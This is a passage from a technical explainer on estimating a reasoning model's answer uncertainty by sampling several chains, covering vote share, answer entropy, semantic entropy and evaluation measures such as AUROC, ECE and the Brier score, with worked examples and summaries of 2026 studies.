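# Estimating a reasoning model's uncertainty by sampling several reasoning chains

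## What an answer's uncertainty is and how an estimate of it is judged

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Given a competition mathematics question, it may write many pages of trial calculations and abandon a failed approach before stating a result. Its wrong answers can be as fluently argued and as confidently stated as its right ones, so a user also needs an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. One way to get this estimate is to run the model several times on the same question and compare the final answers.

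The runs differ because language models generate text partly at random. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran one model at a temperature of 1.0 and two others at 0.6, as the developers recommend, and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run. In a text that long, a different token early on can change the reasoning that follows. One complete run, including the reasoning and the final answer, is called a *chain*.

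### One chain and the sum over chains

Let x stand for the question, r for a reasoning text and a for a final answer. The probability that a fresh chain ends in the answer a is

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | r, x)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text that the model could write. The factor p(r | x) is the chance of that particular text. The factor p(a | r, x) is the chance that the model, having written it, goes on to give the answer a. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use this formula to argue that the uncertainty that matters for reasoning is uncertainty over answers, after adding up all the routes that lead to each. A single completion shows one route.

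Suppose a question contains an ambiguous phrase that the model reads one way in 60% of runs and another way in the other 40%. After the more common reading, it answers 18 with probability 0.99 and 24 with probability 0.01. After the less common reading, these probabilities are swapped. The overall probability of 18 is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But someone who runs the model once and gets the less common reading sees the answer 24 with a probability of 0.99. That is a correct value for p(24 | r, x), but it is only one factor in one term of the sum and doesn't account for the other reading.

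Del and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may try and discard several candidate solutions within one chain, so a single run could reflect some of the uncertainty that older models showed only across runs. How much of it a single run reflects has to be measured.

Nobody can compute the whole sum because there are too many possible texts, but it can be estimated by sampling independent chains. If six of ten chains end in 18, the estimate of p(18 | x) is 0.6. Self-consistency uses the same counts to return the most common final answer, and the fraction of chains that end in that answer is its *vote share*.

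### Which answer has to be right

The probability that an answer is right can refer to different events. The *solve rate* is the probability that a newly sampled chain ends in the correct answer. It depends on the question, the model and the sampling settings, and is defined before any chain is sampled. Once a chain has been sampled, one can estimate the probability that its particular answer is right, using its text as extra evidence. If a system returns the majority answer from several chains, the probability that this answer is right depends on the solve rate, how the wrong answers are spread, and the number of chains.

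If 24 is the correct answer to the ambiguous question, the solve rate is about 0.40. An ideal judge would give a 1 to a particular chain that ended in 24, because that chain is right. The majority answer over a large sample is 18, which is wrong. With only two possible answers and a solve rate of 0.4, the majority is right 40% of the time with one chain, 35% with three and 15% with twenty-five. If the solve rate stays at 0.4 but the other 60% is spread over six wrong answers at 10% each, the most common answer in a large sample will nearly always be correct, although most single chains will still be wrong.

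Such divergence is common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. He drew at least 64 samples per question. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. That chance fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-hit question and rose by as much as 66 on a few others.

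The difference between the solve rate and the correctness of one chain affects both training and testing. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to write one confidence figure before reasoning and another after answering. They scored the first against the share of correct runs on the same question and the second against the correctness of that one run. They argue that a figure written before reasoning cannot depend on how the reasoning went, so it makes little sense to reward or penalize it for the chance outcome of a single run.

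Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that a score's expected squared error against single responses exceeds its squared error against the solve rate by exactly the variance of correctness. At a solve rate of 0.4, that variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a score of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24 against single responses even though it matches the solve rate exactly.

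On problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the chance that at least one of k samples would be right. For the model Qwen3-8B, knowing whether one sampled response was right was a poor guide to the results of many. A predictor that used only this information had a mean squared error of 0.054 at k = 1 and 0.154 at k = 64. The error of a small classifier they trained to estimate the solve rate fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

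If a system samples several chains and returns the most common answer, the natural target for an uncertainty estimate is whether that answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, uses this as the primary outcome for that reason and records the solve rate separately.

### Agreement describes the model

The sum over chains that gives p(a | x) could be computed precisely without an answer key, and the result would describe only what the model tends to write. If 95% of chains end in 18, the calculation may be easy, or the model may be applying the same mistaken rule every time. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which measures how tightly the outputs group together but not whether the group is right.

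The objection is hard to dispute for a single question taken alone, but agreement can still be informative if we measure how often it has gone with right answers on other questions. We can sort several hundred questions with known answers by vote share and count how often the majority answer was right at each level. If answers with a vote share near 0.9 were right 85% of the time, then a share of 0.9 on a new question supports a confidence of about 0.85, but only to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones.

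How often answers with a given vote share are correct also depends on the model and the prompt. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. Vote share was weakly correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step working, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. These are older models without reasoning training, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

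### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It has *discrimination* if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. It has *calibration* if answers given confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Five invented answers, each to a different question, show how the usual measures work.

| Score | Outcome | Coverage if the system answers down to this row | Error rate among those answers |
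|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with half credit for ties, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three right and two wrong answers in the table make six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83, although 0.45 would then be a strangely low score for the safest answer.

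The expected calibration error (**ECE**) sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose the answer with a score of 0.2 is in one bin and the other four are in another. The four have an average score of 0.75 and three of them are right, so their gap is zero. The low bin has a gap of 0.2 and a weight of one fifth, so the ECE is 0.04. If the upper bin is split into a pair with 0.9 and 0.8 and a pair with 0.7 and 0.6, the first pair averages 0.85 with both right, and the second averages 0.65 with one right. Each pair has a gap of 0.15, and the ECE rises to 0.16. Only the bins have changed, so an ECE means little without its binning rule. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score for the same bins, and points below the diagonal indicate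 overconfidence.

The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the table it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.148, and most of that comes from the wrong answer with a score of 0.7. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (its "resolution"). *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into a part for each of these and a third part that depends only on how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with.

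The last two columns of the table form the **risk-coverage curve**, which describes a system that answers only its highest-scoring questions and declines the rest. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. In the table, the system can answer two of the five questions without a mistake, but answering all five raises the risk to 40%. A good score keeps the risk low for as long as possible as coverage increases. How many questions a system should answer depends on how serious its errors would be.

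A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding which answer to distrust. If we replace all five scores with 0.6, the overall fraction of right answers, or *base rate*, then answers with the score 0.6 are right exactly 60% of the time, and the ECE is zero. But every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and declining questions by score does no better than declining them at random.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is right half the time. A score that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.25, worse than the ECE of zero for a constant score of 0.5. The Brier score correctly ranks the first score as better, at 0.0625 against 0.25 for the constant.

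Poor scale is a lesser fault than poor ordering. Given some questions with known answers, one can stretch or shift a badly scaled score until it fits, but no rescaling can make a constant score rank answers. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their comparison partly because vote share over a few chains can take only a few values and because the confidence figures that models write are often badly scaled. AUROC is a reasonable choice for ranking methods, but someone who wants to read 0.9 as "wrong one time in ten" still has to check calibration.

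### Telling questions apart and telling chains apart

AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers by their scores. When a test set holds several chains per question, the two answers in a pair may come from the same question or from different ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5 because all the scores there are equal. The score identifies the easy question but doesn't help in choosing among the ten responses to the hard one.

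Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and they contribute 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. In the 82 pairs from different questions, the right answer is ranked above the wrong one 81 times, which contributes the other 0.81. As the number of questions grows, λ shrinks towards zero, and with one chain per question it is zero. A pooled AUROC can then be arbitrarily high without measuring how well the score separates right from wrong attempts at the same question.

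In real data λ is tiny. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA Diamond. One of their scores was the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over all tokens of a response. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of all right-wrong pairs. The right response had the higher score in 80% of these different-question pairs, but in only 58% of same-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was still 0.799 because there were too few same-question pairs to lower it much.

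Part of this contrast comes from which questions are counted. A question that the model always or never solves has no right-wrong pairs of its own, but it is easy to tell from the others. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the average score on a question ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them. This figure was 0.740, while the *within-question AUROC*, averaged over questions, was 0.615. When they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the first figure fell to 0.666, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically clear for this score.

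A score can reach a high pooled AUROC from problem difficulty alone, without using any of the reasoning it judges. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public generations from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems had only one other attempt, and the score's pooled AUROC was 0.873. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for models that carry out tasks over many steps. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

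Bulut then rebuilt a published type of classifier that reads a model's internal activations after the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 when problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than chance, within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to test. Pooling whole benchmarks of unequal difficulty causes the same trouble, and *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that it can even reverse the ranking of two methods.

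Within-question ranking is stronger for some models and scores, however. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) holds difficulty constant and finds that the confidence a model states in words still separates right from wrong attempts, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. Among the models Zhou and colleagues tested, within-question AUROC for the same token score ranged from 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B. Only a within-question test can show whether a given model and score have this signal.

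Whether a score needs to distinguish between chains for the same question depends on its use. The vote share of the majority answer is a single number per question, the same for every chain, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5 by construction. This doesn't matter when the score is used to decide which majority answers to trust, because that requires comparing one question with another. It still makes sense to check whether the score does better than a quick estimate of difficulty from the question alone.

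Picking the best chain or weighting the votes requires scores that discriminate between correct and incorrect chains for the same question. Even that may not be enough for weighted voting. Zhou and colleagues describe a set of five responses in which four share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one correct response scores 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2 when the scores for each answer are added up.

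## Sampling the chains and measuring how far their answers agree

Suppose we sample ten chains from a reasoning model on the same arithmetic question. Six end in 42, three in 36 and one in 40, so the majority answer is 42 and its vote share is 0.6. Getting these counts involves fixing the prompt and sampling settings, drawing the chains, extracting a final answer from each, and counting the votes. A mistake at any of these steps can change the vote share without raising an error.

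### Fixing the prompt and the settings

The model, prompt and settings must stay the same across all ten chains. They must also match those used to calibrate the vote share on questions with known answers.

The temperature controls how much the chains can differ. A token with probability p at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. If the model gives 0.7 to one token and 0.3 to another at temperature 1, the likelier token rises to 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.2, and at zero the software always picks it. If those two tokens begin two readings of an ambiguous question, ten chains at 0.2 will nearly all follow the same reading. Their agreement then comes from the low temperature and is little evidence about the question.

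The exact temperature seems to matter less within the usual range. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting over chains, sampling at 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the other two. The accuracy of the majority answer held up when they varied the temperature and the rules for discarding unlikely tokens. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) used agreement between chains to calibrate confidence. They tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and found no significant difference. Both results are averages over many questions, and the vote share on a single question can still change with the temperature.

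The token limit needs as much care, because a reasoning model can use it up before giving an answer. This can happen on Claude Fable 5.2, where reasoning counts towards the limit on output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Long chains are most at risk, and they may not be a random subset. If it takes more steps to reach 36 than 42, a tight limit could cut off exactly the three chains that would have answered 36. Counting only the finished chains would then give 42 six votes out of seven, a share of 0.86 instead of 0.6.

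It helps to record why each chain stopped. If many hit the length limit, the safest course is to raise it and rerun the whole set. Rerunning only the cut-off chains may replace long chains with short ones, which keeps part of the bias.

### Drawing independent chains

Each chain needs a fresh request with the same prompt. If a user asks for another attempt in the same conversation, the model generates the second answer with the first in its context. Software that runs a model locally may reuse a random seed and produce the same chain each time.

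Wang and colleagues found that voting was less accurate when they replaced random sampling with beam search, which extends several high-probability texts in parallel, because the resulting texts were too alike. They also ran a model 40 times without random sampling, changing only the order of the worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, LaMDA-137B's majority answer was right 19.2% of the time with reordered prompts and 27.7% with 40 sampled chains.

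On a hosted service, different models may answer requests that look identical. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model name, chat-latest, that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently offers, and OpenAI changed that model on October 7 and November 24, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has an optional setting that sends declined requests to another Claude model. A model update or a fallback of this kind could mix two models' answers into one vote share. A careful user requests a fixed model version, leaves the fallback off, and counts declined requests as refusals.

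### Extracting and normalizing the answers

A parser is a short program that finds the final answer in a chain's text. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". This works if the model follows the expected format, but a chain that ended with "The answer is 6 × 7 = 42" would count as a vote for 6. Arzhantsev and colleagues read the answer from a box that the model puts around its final expression, which makes such mistakes less likely.

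The parser must then decide which answers are equal. Suppose the six chains that found 42 wrote it as 42 three times, as 42.0 twice and as 84/2 once. Exact text matching would give 42 only three votes, level with 36, and its vote share would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 even though the model's reasoning had not changed. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) avoid the simplest mismatches by converting numbers to a common format, so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues check mathematical answers with Math-Verify, a software library that can handle fractions and algebra because it compares expressions symbolically.

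Normalization can also merge different answers. A parser that strips units would count 42 metres and 42 kilometres as the same answer, and one that rounds to whole numbers would count 41.6 as a vote for 42. Reading a few dozen chains next to their extracted answers is an easy way to find both kinds of mistake.

Some chains contain no answer that the parser can read. Silently dropping them has the same effect as dropping cut-off chains, and so does drawing replacements until ten chains parse. Counting missing answers as a separate category is better because it keeps the denominator at ten and the failures visible. These failures can be common. Zollo and colleagues left three of their nine models out of the question-answering tests because the three didn't reliably follow the format that automatic extraction required.

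### What providers let users see and set

The choice of uncertainty method depends on what the user can get from the model. Vote share needs only the final answers. *Semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are, also works from text, although the grouping often requires a second model. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Answer-token probability*, the probability the model gives to the tokens of its final answer, can be used only if the user can see token probabilities. A *probe* is a small classifier applied to the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, so the user needs access to those values.

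| Signal | What it needs | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Open-weight model on one's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Final answers | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Final answers and a way to compare meanings | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | One extra line of text | Yes | Yes |
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | No | Yes |
| Probe | Activations | No | Yes |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities when reasoning is on. Users can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even where they can, the token probabilities would come from a model answering without its usual reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026 with its own migration guide, so users of the newer models have to check the rules again.

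Anthropic's models have similar restrictions. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1 there, and the layer treats higher values as 1. It returns one response per request, so ten chains take ten requests. It also ignores the random seed and never supplies token probabilities. In Anthropic's own interface, users of Claude Fable 5.2 must leave out the temperature, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting it can cause an error on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. This interface can return a summary of the reasoning.

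Users can't set the temperature too low on these models, but they also can't raise it to look for more variation. They can set the effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons. The default is high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who switches between them without setting it also samples the chains at a different effort level.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have none of these limits. Using such models, Zollo and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's activations at the last token to predict whether another chain would agree. For models that supply only text, they built a version that runs the question and response through a separate small model and uses that model's activations.

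### From a voting rule to a confidence score

Let a₁, …, a_K be the normalized answers from K chains. The share of chains that give a particular answer a is

p̂(a) = (number of chains with aᵢ = a) / K

and the vote share is the largest of these values, V = max_a p̂(a).

Wang and colleagues took a majority vote among the answers from sampled chains to raise accuracy. They reasoned that correct lines of thought, however varied, should agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones. With 40 chains per question, PaLM-540B's majority answer was right on 74.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56.5% when the model wrote one chain and always took the most likely token. Weighting each vote by the chain's length-adjusted probability did no better, at 74.1%. They also found that the share of chains agreeing with the majority was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that low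 agreement could indicate low confidence.

In newer work, Zollo and colleagues estimate agreement, which they define for a given answer a as the probability that an independent chain gives an equivalent answer. If all chains use the same settings, this probability is p(a | x). Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, answers with more agreement were more often right.

Vote share leaves out how the losing votes fall. A 6–4 split and the 6–3–1 split of the ten chains both have a vote share of 0.6. The entropy of the answers,

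H = −Σ_a p̂(a) ln p̂(a),

tells them apart. It is zero when every chain agrees and grows as the votes spread over more answers. The 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.67 and the 6–3–1 split has 0.90. Whether the extra detail helps to predict errors is a matter for testing, since a single stray vote for 40 may be only noise.

### How much ten votes can establish

The share of 42 among ten chains is an estimate of p(42 | x), and a second set of ten would probably give a different number. Its standard error is

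√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15.

The 95% Wilson interval for the probability of 42 runs from 0.31 to 0.83, so ten chains are too few to tell whether the model gives 42 more than half the time. They may not even show which answer is most likely. If the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another answer would finish ahead of 42 in about 11% of fresh sets of ten, and 42 would tie for the lead in another 8%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of K, so using 40 chains would halve it.

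If all ten chains agree, the same formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly too optimistic. Let q be the combined probability of all the other answers. Ten chains miss every one of them with probability (1 − q)^10. That chance stays above 5% until q reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If ten sampled chains all give the same answer, the model could still answer differently up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 40 unanimous chains the limit falls to 7%, and getting it below 5% takes at least 59. These limits describe how often further chains would give a different answer, not whether the unanimous answer is right.

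Vote share is also too high on average when K is small. The leading answer is whichever one got the most votes, so its share includes some of the luck that put it ahead. The share for an answer chosen in advance is correct on average. With true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote share averages 0.73 with two chains, 0.66 with five and 0.62 with ten. The inflation is greatest when the answers are close. A model that gives two answers with probability 0.5 each also has an average vote share of 0.62 over ten chains, although neither answer is more likely than not.

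With a single chain, the vote share is always 1. With two, it is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they differ, so it can only sort questions into two groups. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two chains agree 46% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they agree on an answer other than 42.

The upward bias does little harm if someone has measured accuracy at each vote share on similar questions with the same K, because the measured accuracy already reflects the bias. It becomes a problem when they use accuracies measured with 40 chains to interpret a vote share from five.

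Another remedy is to take the answer from the first chain and then count how many of the others agree with it. If the first of the ten chains had answered 42, five of the remaining nine would agree, giving an estimate of 0.56. If it had answered 36, two of the nine would agree, giving 0.22. The estimate has no upward bias because the first chain's answer is used whether or not it is the most common one.

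Zollo and colleagues show that two chains per question can be enough to estimate agreement when there are many questions. Checking whether two answers agree is nearly useless for estimating the probability of agreement on that one question. But over many questions with similar scores on another measure, such as token probability, the fraction of pairs that agree estimates the average probability of agreement. The method fits a non-decreasing step function to these outcomes, which converts the other measure into an estimate of how often a new chain would agree. After that, the system needs only one chain for each new question.

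Their method mathematically guarantees that the converted scores become calibrated to agreement as the number of questions grows. The bound on the calibration error shrinks roughly with the inverse sixth root of that number, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness, because agreement and accuracy can differ among answers with the same score.

### Tests of disagreement as a warning

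Arana and colleagues tested how well disagreement among just five answers predicts that the majority answer is wrong. They sampled GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0.7. The 130 prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. This gave 520 prompt-model pairs.

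| Five answers | Pairs | Wrong majority answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

That is a large difference for a signal that takes so little effort to compute. But in 40 of the 101 errors, every chain gave the same answer, so no rule based on these votes could have caught them.

A system that answered only when its entropy was below a threshold performed identically for every threshold up to 0.5. It answered 81.0% of prompts and was right on 90.5% of those. With five votes, a 4–1 split has an entropy of just over 0.50, the lowest possible without unanimity, so all those thresholds require the five answers to agree. Arana and colleagues take the identical performance as a sign that the rule needs little tuning, but it follows from using only five votes.

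Raising the threshold to 0.6 also accepts answers with 4–1 splits. This raised coverage to 94.2% and lowered accuracy to 84.2%, which implies that the majority answers in those splits were right only about 46% of the time. In this experiment, their 80% vote share would have greatly overestimated their chance of being right.

The AUROC of the entropy score ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of task, it was 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on the mathematics problems and 0.96 on the constraint tasks. The constraint-task figure deserves little weight because the parser recorded whether each response satisfied the constraint, so the votes already showed which responses were correct. A user with such a checker could apply it directly to the response.

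The same paper's comparison with semantic entropy is also uninformative. Arana and colleagues computed semantic entropy by grouping answers that matched exactly, and they acknowledge that, for answers of this kind, it is functionally equivalent to their own measure. They sampled the answers without prompting the models to reason step by step, so the error rates may not carry over to long chains.

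*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and again drew five samples per question. Answer entropy was the strongest overall of the three existing signals used for comparison. For DeepSeek-R1, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on synthetic arithmetic problems and 0.76 on MATH-500, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the model's stated confidence.

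These figures measure how well entropy predicts something easier than whether the majority answer is right. Chaudhury and colleagues labelled a question unreliable unless all five samples were correct. By that rule, the ten chains that split 6–3–1 would count as unreliable even if 42 were the right answer. Two different answers can't both be correct, so any real disagreement guarantees the label, and entropy can miss an unreliable question only when all five samples give the same wrong answer. If the counting and the grading treated the same answers as equal, the AUROC of 0.76 means that this happened on nearly half of the questions labelled unreliable.

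## Semantic entropy for answers that can be worded in many ways

Vote counting works when a parser can tell that 42 and 42.0 are the same answer, but it fails when the answers are sentences, because no parser can anticipate every phrasing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If ten chains each worded that answer differently, exact matching would give a vote share of 0.1 and an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, which are the values for complete disagreement.

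*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which compares answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed could change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D. Semantic entropy can detect such errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

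### From sentences to groups

The method relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold because the year leaves the day open. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question under the same settings.
2. Use an entailment model to check, for pairs of answers, whether each one entails the other.
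3. Put two answers in the same group only if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The entailment model can be a small classifier trained for the task or a general language model, and Farquhar and colleagues used both kinds. It should get the question along with each answer, because an answer like "in 1998" isn't a complete statement on its own.

If group C contains n_C of the K answers, its share is p̂(C) = n_C / K. Semantic entropy is the entropy from the previous section, computed with these group shares. For the ten chains that split 6–3–1 between 42, 36 and 40, it is still 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the three chains that found 36 wrote "thirty-six", "36 in total" and "three dozen", and the entailment model failed to match them, the split would become 6–1–1–1–1 and the entropy would rise to 1.23, although the chains agree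 as much as before. Breaking a group with share p into m equal parts always adds p ln m, which here is 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33. The vote share stays at 0.6 because it depends only on the largest group.

*Semantic Uncertainty* describes a version that adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer s gives p(s | x), the chance that the model writes exactly that text. In a simple form, the weight of a group is

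w(C) = Σ_{s in C} p(s | x) / Σ_s p(s | x),

where the sums run over the distinct texts in the sample, and w(C) replaces p̂(C) in the entropy. Suppose three samples are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. By count, Paris has two thirds of the answers. By weight, it has 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

Using the weights provides more information from a small sample, but the practical gain seems slight. Farquhar and colleagues devised the count-based version because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities when they ran their experiments. The count-based version performed about as well as the weighted one.

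### Group the final answers, not the chains

One chain may reach 42 by multiplying 6 by 7 and another by subtracting 8 from 50. Neither text entails the other, so grouping whole chains by entailment would tend to put each chain in its own group. The entropy would then be near its maximum for both easy and hard questions. Standard entailment classifiers are also trained on pairs of sentences, not on texts thousands of tokens long.

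He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, instead extract the final answer from each chain and compute the count-based entropy over those answers. They use it to collect worked examples for prompts when there is no answer key, keeping only questions whose entropy is below a threshold. In a small pilot on four sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the majority answers that passed ranged from 91% on GSM8K to 100% on MultiArith. The 100% is weak evidence that the filter works, since every method they compared also solved all the MultiArith test problems.

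He and colleagues divide the entropy by ln K, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The 6–3–1 split then scores 0.39. These normalized scores aren't comparable across different numbers of chains. A model that divides evenly between two answers has an entropy of about 0.69 however many chains we sample. Dividing by ln 10 gives 0.30 and dividing by ln 40 gives 0.19, so the model would look more certain about the same question with forty chains than with ten.

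Long chains also distort weights based on sequence probability. Suppose the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3. A chain of 5,000 tokens then has a log-probability of −1,500 and one of 5,100 tokens has −1,530, so the shorter chain is about ten trillion times as probable. If the weights include the reasoning text, a single chain will usually get nearly all the weight, and the entropy will then be close to zero even if the ten chains gave ten different answers.

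Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the effect of length, but then the weights hardly differ. Chains that average −0.25 and −0.35 per token get weights of 0.78 and 0.70. Using only the probability of the answer's own tokens, given the chain, also produces nearly equal weights if those probabilities are all near 1. Both adjustments therefore give results close to a plain count. Counting is also sound in principle, because sampling already produces each chain in proportion to its probability, so weighting by that probability again is unnecessary.

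### Where it differs from vote share

For short exact answers, semantic entropy and vote share use the same counts. If only two answers appear, they rank questions identically, because the entropy falls as the larger group grows. With five chains or fewer they never contradict each other, although entropy breaks some ties. Contradictions become possible with six chains. Here is a clear case with ten:

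| Split | Vote share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

The 5–5 question looks safer by entropy, and the 6–1–1–1–1 question looks safer by vote share. If the system will return the most common answer, vote share seems the more sensible guide here, because the first question has two tied answers while the second has one that leads each of the others by five votes. This is only one example, though, and settling the choice for a given task requires testing both measures on questions with known answers.

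Entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average, because the sample often misses the rarer answers. If three answers have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, but the estimate from ten chains averages 0.78. Like the upward bias in vote share, this bias makes the model look more certain than it is.

### Missed merges, wrong merges and partial overlap

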